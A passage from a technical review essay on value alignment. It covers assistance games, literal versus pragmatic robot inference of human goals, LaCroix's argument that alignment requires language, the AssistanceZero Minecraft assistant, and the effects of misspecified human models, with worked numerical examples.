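In the second test, an assistant planned meals in a simulated kitchen for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 59 per cent of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56 per cent for new ones. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied about 44 per cent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of preferences, nearly the same share as an assistant that always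 asked, and it asked an eleventh as many questions.

These are large reductions, but every user was simulated. Human judges agreed with the simulated user's decision to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases, so the simulation was reasonable on that point. The simulation does not show how real people react to being asked, or how often they reply unclearly.

### Is language necessary?

LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues for a stronger claim, that without language no machine can come close enough to sharing human values when the stakes are high. The argument has seven steps:

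1. When one party acts on behalf of another, the problems come mainly from one of them knowing something the other doesn't.
2. Getting an AI system to act on human values is a problem with the same structure.
3. So it is mainly a problem of unequal information.
4. Solving such a problem takes some means of passing on information, and a more complex problem takes a richer one.
5. So complex cases of value alignment need a rich means of passing on information.
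6. Language is uniquely rich in this respect.
7. So complex value alignment needs language.

LaCroix supports the opening claim with a result from economics. An employer who knows everything her employee knows can write a contract that makes him do exactly what she wants, even if their interests conflict. Shared interests alone are not enough. If she thinks of a number and they both win a prize if he guesses it, he will usually fail even though he wants to succeed. The guessing game is an assistance game in which the human can't act.

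But the two examples involve different information. The contract works because the employer knows what the employee knows and does, while the guessing game depends on what the human wants. Telling a machine what the human wants addresses only uncertainty about her wishes. That is the only difficulty in an assistance game, because the robot's objective is her reward by definition. A machine with a different objective could understand every word and still do something else. LaCroix accepts that information alone cannot cause action, and claims only that language is necessary, not sufficient.

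Nyrup (2026), reviewing LaCroix's later book in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, doubts the comparison with employees for a related reason. An employee usually knows more than the employer about his own abilities and conduct, but an AI system may lack this knowledge of itself or be unable to use it as a person would.

Assistance games most strongly challenge the step from rich information to language, because any action in these games can convey information. If the human has four actions, a sequence of ten moves can distinguish more than a million goals, and 665 moves are enough for the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in the Minecraft experiment. The players need only an agreed list of which sequence stands for which goal. LaCroix defines language by its structure, in which the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.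 A plain list has no such structure, so in principle the players can communicate any goal from a finite set without language.

In practice, nobody could learn a list with 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, but anyone can describe a house that has never existed. A defender of the argument could reply that any code people could learn would need reusable parts, and would therefore be a language. LaCroix makes a similar argument about machines that might one day read goals directly from the brain, reasoning that thought itself may be structured like language. This reply protects the conclusion by widening the definition of language, so that a system of gestures with enough structure would count too.

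LaCroix also considers whether IRL is a counterexample and gives several reasons to think it isn't: many reward functions fit the same behaviour, people don't act optimally, and telling is faster than showing. The first problem also affects words, since "the red key" fitted three keys and "pick the spotted red one" fits many reward functions. As for the second, models of noisily rational choice already allow for mistakes. The first two objections are also weaker when the person is trying to inform the observer, because she can choose actions that rule out other reward functions.

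The point about speed is stronger, because a machine can't wait to see enough examples when a mistake could be disastrous. Words can also refer to things that aren't there. A guide can't easily demonstrate that a mushroom is poisonous where none grows, but she can say so in a sentence.

All this favours the weaker conclusion of LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, that language is at least highly valuable for aligning values. The maze results fit this conclusion well, since words revealed more about the goal than actions did, and the two together revealed more than either alone.

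The 2022 version adds the concern that alignment might come too late. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that a machine with full command of language would be at or near human-level intelligence in everything else. If that is right, and alignment needs language, then people could align a machine only after building one they might be unable to control. LaCroix notes that Bostrom's suggestion is informal and may be wrong. Language models now interpret most incomplete instructions as the speaker intended, while developers can still retrain them or switch them off, so the language abilities useful for alignment seem to have arrived earlier than feared.

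LaCroix denied in 2022 that such models have language at all, because they learn patterns in text without grasping its meaning. But language matters to the argument because it conveys information about goals. If a model reliably does what an incomplete request was meant to achieve, it has received that information, whether or not it understands the words as a person does.

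## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Every inference about a person's goal depends on a model of how she acts and speaks. The lawn example shows two ways a robot can get that model wrong. If she is trying to teach the robot by walking along the pavement, a literal robot learns less from her walk than it could. If she is only walking home, a pragmatic robot may become certain that the grass is forbidden, even if she could have walked on it. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does more harm.

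### Four pairs of human and robot

Their answer covers every game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff. Let U(H, R) be the payoff when the human follows policy H and the robot follows policy R. H₀ and R₀ are the literal human and robot, H₁ is the pedagogic human and R₁ is the pragmatic robot. The payoffs then have a fixed order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The proof needs one line for each inequality:

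1. R₁ is the best response to H₁, so R₀ cannot earn more with H₁.
2. By definition, H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
3. R₀ is the best response to H₀, so R₁ cannot earn more with H₀.

The pragmatic robot with a literal human is therefore the worst of the four pairs, and the literal robot with a pedagogic human is either best or second best. This ranking holds whatever mistakes the human makes, as long as the second line remains true, and whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's guess.

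The block-building example shows how far apart the pairs can be. Suppose the robot's starting probability for shape A is 0.1, and the human makes no mistakes. The literal robot finishes shape B whatever she does. With the pragmatic robot, a side move leads to A and an upward move leads to B. A pedagogic human who wants B always moves up, but a literal one does so only half the time. The table gives the chance that each pair builds the right shape:

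| Human | Robot | If she wants A | If she wants B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pragmatic | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

These figures are a calculation from the rules of the example, not the result of an experiment.

Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot may be the safer choice. In one sense this always holds, because the literal robot's worst case, U(H₀, R₀), is at least as good as the pragmatic robot's, U(H₀, R₁). But a designer who can choose the robot but not the human also needs to know how much each robot loses when it is wrong about the human. With a starting probability of 0.1, a literal robot loses 0.10 if the human is pedagogic, and a pragmatic robot loses 0.35 if the human is literal.

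With a starting probability of 0.25, the four overall figures are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.625. The order is the same, but the literal robot's mistake now loses 0.25 and the pragmatic robot's loses only 0.125. If both kinds of human are equally likely, the literal robot is better when the starting probability is below 0.2, and the pragmatic robot is better between 0.2 and 1/3. Above 1/3, the two robots act alike.

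### A test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan then compared the robots on the demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected with coloured tiles. Each robot started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions, watched a demonstration, and guessed the function that was most probable after the demonstration. The human models used the parameter values that Ho and colleagues had found fit people best.

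As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were showing it. The pragmatic robot should have done best with the showing group, but the literal robot was slightly more accurate there too. That difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that literal interpretation is better for people who teach. The pragmatic robot's expected advantage did appear when Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated humans who followed the models exactly.

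People asked to teach do not always teach in the way the model expects. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the doing group, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group in which 30 per cent of people acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

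They also tried a model in which each person switches between the two styles from one step to the next. A half-and-half mixture best fitted the showing group as a whole, but a mixture with just 1 per cent of one style still fitted far better than either style alone. This is probably because a pure model can assign almost no probability to a move that someone actually made. If the literal model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the pedagogic model gives it one in two, mixing in 1 per cent of the pedagogic model raises the probability to about one in 200.

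Neither kind of mixing explains the whole result, because at 90 per cent the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one. People must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified. The mixed model described people much better, but giving it to the pragmatic robot did not make the robot's guesses more accurate.

Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach instead of robots that assume more about the teacher. Their suggestion fits Malik and colleagues' cooking simulations, in which a pedagogic human did as well with one kind of literal robot as with a pragmatic one. But the evidence from people comes from a single task, and the participants believed they were teaching another person. People who had used a particular robot for months might teach it more consistently.

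### Predicting behaviour and inferring goals

It seems odd that a better description of people should not lead to better guesses about their goals. Milli and Dragan prove that it can even lead to worse ones. Their example uses abstract symbols, but the numbers also fit a kitchen. Suppose people come in to make soup or a sandwich, and a robot records which ingredient they prepare first on nine visits:

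| | Tomatoes | Meat | Bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sandwich | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 does the same for soup, but for a sandwich it reverses them, giving meat a probability of 2/3 and bread 1/3. The probability of all nine first steps, given the goals, is (2/3)⁶(1/3)³ under Model 1 and (2/3)⁴(1/3)⁵ under Model 2, so Model 1 assigns four times as much probability to what people did.

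Now suppose the robot has to work out the goals from the first steps, starting each time with an even prior. Under either model, tomatoes always mean soup and bread always means a sandwich, so only the three visits that began with meat make a difference. Model 1 gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after meat, so the probability it assigns to the true goals on all three visits is (1/2)³ = 1/8, or 0.125. Model 2 gives soup 1/3 and a sandwich 2/3. One of the three visits was for soup and two were for a sandwich, so its score is (1/3)(2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148. (The paper appears to misprint the exponent as 3, which would reverse the comparison.)

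Model 2 scores higher because its error happens to cancel a second error in the robot's prior. The robot assumes that both meals are equally popular, although two thirds of the visits were for a sandwich. With the correct prior, Model 1 would score 4/27 (about 0.148) and Model 2 would score 16/125 (0.128).

Even with the right prior, a model can predict people's movements very well overall and still mislead the robot about their goals. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another, while predictive accuracy also depends on details unrelated to goals. For example, a model might predict exactly how often people pause at a junction, whatever they want, but exaggerate how much their goals affect which way they turn. Designers could fit the model to goals directly, but Milli and Dragan point out that this is a much harder calculation, because every adjustment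 changes the probabilities of all the goals at once.

### Control that the human may not use

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that other things matter besides sensitivity to the model. They argue that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does and so gives her more control over the result.

The block example supports the claim about control. With a starting probability of 0.1, only the pragmatic robot lets the person choose between A and B, and it does so whether or not she knows it interprets her moves as signals.

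But people benefit from control only if they use it. A literal human who wants B asks for A by accident half the time, and the robot's greater responsiveness does not make up for the resulting failures.

The argument is stronger if the person and the robot work together more than once. A person who wanted B but got A from the pragmatic robot can learn to move up next time, whereas a person who wants A can't get it from the literal robot by acting differently. How much this matters depends on how quickly people notice the pattern and how serious the early mistakes are. If most people never adapt, a designer who expects people to want A one time in ten should still prefer the literal robot, because the pragmatic robot is the better choice only when more than 78 per cent of people signal.

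### Correcting the model along the way

The proposal that introduced Alice, Bob and their three messages about shapes is more optimistic about errors. Under that proposal, an AI system would treat everything its developers give it, including their words, its own code and its model of people, as evidence of what they meant. If the code and the model started out close enough to what the developers intended, the system could find and correct the remaining mistakes. Many slightly different starting points would then lead to the same result.

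In a variation on the block example, suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the human is pedagogic and allows a 1 per cent chance that she is literal. The starting probability of A is still 10 per cent. After she moves to the side, the robot gives B a probability of only 4 per cent and finishes A. She then takes the robot's block away, which she is 50 times as likely to do if she wants B as if she wants A. This raises the probability of B to 69 per cent. A robot that was certain she was pedagogic would have ruled out B after her first move, and no later evidence could have raised its probability above zero.

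The correction works because the robot's model already included the truth as a possibility and the robot interpreted her second action correctly. If it had taken her removing the block as a request to build A somewhere else, it would have become more confident in its mistake.

The proposal explicitly leaves most of the problem unsolved. Developers would still need a good enough model of how people communicate and way to tell the system what human values are. Nobody has calculated how close to correct the starting point must be, or which errors matter most. Letting the system revise all its assumptions also involves a trade-off, because it then has no fixed ones to fall back on if it starts too far from the truth.

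### Learning the human model from data

Laidlaw and colleagues took a more practical approach with their Minecraft assistant. They built eight models of human behaviour rather than choosing one theory in advance, compared the models with real players, and trained an assistant to work with each.

The assistant's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. One neural network estimates which block belongs at each location in the finished house, what the human will do next, which actions look promising and how much reward to expect. A search procedure then uses these estimates to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose an action. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, has to learn to predict and act at the same time from the reward alone. The basic PPO assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most early guesses about an unknown house are wrong and lose points.

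The eight human models fell into three types. Two learned to build houses by maximising reward, and one of these approximated noisily rational choice. Three learned to imitate five people from recordings of 18 house-building sessions. The people worked alone in half of the sessions, and in the other half an experienced player helped them without seeing the plan. The last three models combined imitation with planning, searching for rewarding actions among those a person might plausibly take.

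The table compares the models with people building alone. The prediction error is the cross-entropy, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what people did. For the models based on recordings, the table shows the versions that used all 18 sessions.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
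| Reward only, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The models based on reward alone predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people did. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors added up over a session and left houses unfinished. Imitation with planning predicted almost as well and built nearly as fast as people did.

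Laidlaw and colleagues then tested each assistant with all eight human models. Assistants that had trained with the reward-only models did worst, and those that had trained with imitation and planning did best. The most accurate predictor of single actions was therefore not the best model to train with, a practical counterpart to Milli and Dragan's result. The noisily rational model, the standard assumption in IRL, was one of the worst to train with.

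In simulation, the best human model took 245 building actions to finish 90 per cent of a house alone. With the assistant, it took 179 actions to reach 93 per cent, and the assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that had learned by copying the expert helper only reduced the human model's actions to 241.

Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with each of these two assistants, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the copying assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were especially impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

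This is the best evidence so far that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant when the human model is imperfect. It doesn't settle whether to assume literal or pedagogic humans, because the researchers never asked people to teach and didn't separate signals from other behaviour. The imitation models predicted better when they could use past moves, but this may reflect differences in skill as much as attempts to communicate. The human study also tested only the assistant that did well in simulation, so it didn't measure how much real people would have lost with a worse model.

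### When the two start with different beliefs

Even an accurate model of how people respond to a robot's beliefs is not enough if people are wrong about what the robot believes. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) considers the assistance game's assumption of a common prior unrealistic even between two people.

A mistaken guess about the other's prior can make silence misleading. In the umbrella example, the woman doesn't mention the rain because she thinks the robot already expects it. Suppose she is wrong, and the robot gives rain only a 10 per cent chance and would not pack an umbrella. If the robot assumes that she knows this and would have spoken up about rain, it takes her silence as proof that the weather is dry. A literal robot, which infers nothing from silence, would at least have stayed at 10 per cent.

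Differences like this don't always matter. In the block example, a fully rational pedagogic human moves to the side for A and up for B whatever the robot's prior, as long as the robot hasn't ruled out either shape. She can therefore be quite wrong about the robot's beliefs without misleading it.

Nayebi also calculated how much two agents with different priors would need to communicate to reach agreement. The agents exchange messages about the expected value of some quantity, such as reward, until their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. An earlier result shows that agents who share a prior need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible world states, D. When their priors differ, Nayebi's procedure needs on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages.

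D can be enormous, since there are 10²⁰ ways to fill 20 locations with ten types of block. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that for a broad class of procedures, the communication needed in the worst case grows with D. For two agents and one task, it is at least proportional to Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. When the agents have limited computing power, some procedures that rely on sampling need time exponential in D.

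These are worst-case results about agreeing on a number, and an assistant often needs less than that. It can pack the umbrella without agreeing on the exact chance of rain. Real goals also have structure that an assistant can use. The Minecraft assistant handled far more possible houses than this by predicting each location separately and learning what houses usually look like. Nayebi similarly recommends focusing on a small set of objectives and on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

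Theories of cooperative inference make the even stronger assumption that teacher and learner start from the same table and the same priors. *Common Ground in Cooperative Communication* (Hao, Jhaveri and Shafto, 2023) proves that the two players' separate problems then reduce to one calculation, so that there is "effectively only one agent". In the paper's alternative, each player has a set of acceptable plans for matching messages with meanings, and smaller sets mean that the players know more about each other. The players look for a pair of plans that agree as closely as possible, though sometimes they can only agree approximately.

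Hao and colleagues' model has a setting that determines how strongly the players favour informative plans over predictable ones. If it favours predictability and the players know nothing about each other except their priors, the teacher chooses the same mixture of messages whatever she means, and the learner learns nothing. At the boundary between favouring informativeness and favouring predictability, every plan that both players adopt is equally good, so they still have to settle on one. Hao and colleagues also tested the model in simulations with neural networks, treating more widely scattered random starting values as less common ground. With more scatter, the learner generally recovered the teacher's meaning less accurately. The model takes the players' common ground as given and does not explain how a person and a robot would establish it.

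Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about small differences. They prove that these usually do little harm, and show that players who discover a difference can improve their plan with a simple approximation instead of calculating a new one. If the players use experience to estimate what they share, their plans also stabilize as they gather more data. Both results help a robot that knows it has misunderstood someone, but the robot with the umbrella has no evidence of its mistake.

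### Mistakes that aren't random

The noisily rational choice model treats human error as random, but many human mistakes go consistently in one direction, so more data can make the robot surer of the wrong goal. Suppose a woman prefers to do her tax return today, by a margin of 1 point, but usually puts it off. With β = 1, a robot expects someone with her preference to put it off 27 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference to do so 73 per cent of the time. If the robot initially considers both preferences equally likely, it is 73 per cent sure after one delay that she prefers to wait, and 95 per cent sure after three.

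A robot that accounts for a person's procrastination can do much better than one that doesn't. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew which bias a simulated human had with robots that always assumed noisily rational choice, in random decision problems and in a driving task. It reports that the wrong assumption did much more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a human looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't notice a better one farther away. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that the nearby reward must be nearly as good.

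The robot can also be wrong about which options she had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because she was unable to judge the cheaper one. Suppose that, packaging aside, the flashy one is worth 2 points less to her because of its price, and the robot thinks it equally likely that she values the packaging at 3 points or at nothing. If the robot assumes that she compared both products and β = 1, the purchase raises the probability that she values the packaging to 86 per cent. If she effectively had only one option, the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent. In the most extreme case, her feedback is the worst for her true goal among the options the robot thinks she had, and the robot updates strongly towards the opposite goal. Some errors about her options do much less harm than others, so a designer who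 is unsure what her options were may be able to choose an assumption that risks only the less harmful kind.

Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that an adversary can construct small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify conditions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated and human data supported their theory.

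All this work assumes there is a true reward function to find. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* objects that an assistance game also assumes the human knows this function. People act on prejudices they want to be free of and take on the preferences of the groups they join. Young adults don't want the preferences they should expect to have in old age. An addict may say and show that she wants to continue, although she would never have wanted this if she hadn't become addicted.

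Sometimes what people say conflicts with what they do. A smoker might say every morning that she wants to quit, then buy cigarettes every afternoon. A robot could predict both perfectly and still not know whether to hide the cigarettes or fetch them. It could treat her words as evidence of her goal and her purchases as mistakes, or the other way round. The assistance game provides no basis for choosing between these readings.

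The essay proposes that the robot also learn people's preferences about their own preferences, and treat something as a bias only if the person would agree that it is one. Many people would want their choices not to depend on irrelevant options. A diner who chooses apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry and switches to blueberry would probably call that a mistake. A guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy is also influenced by an option she doesn't choose, but she would defend her decision. The robot would need a further level of preferences to tell these cases apart, and the way it asked questions could influence the answers. The essay suggests reducing that risk by using only behaviour from before the robot could affect it, such as the person's actions over the previous year.
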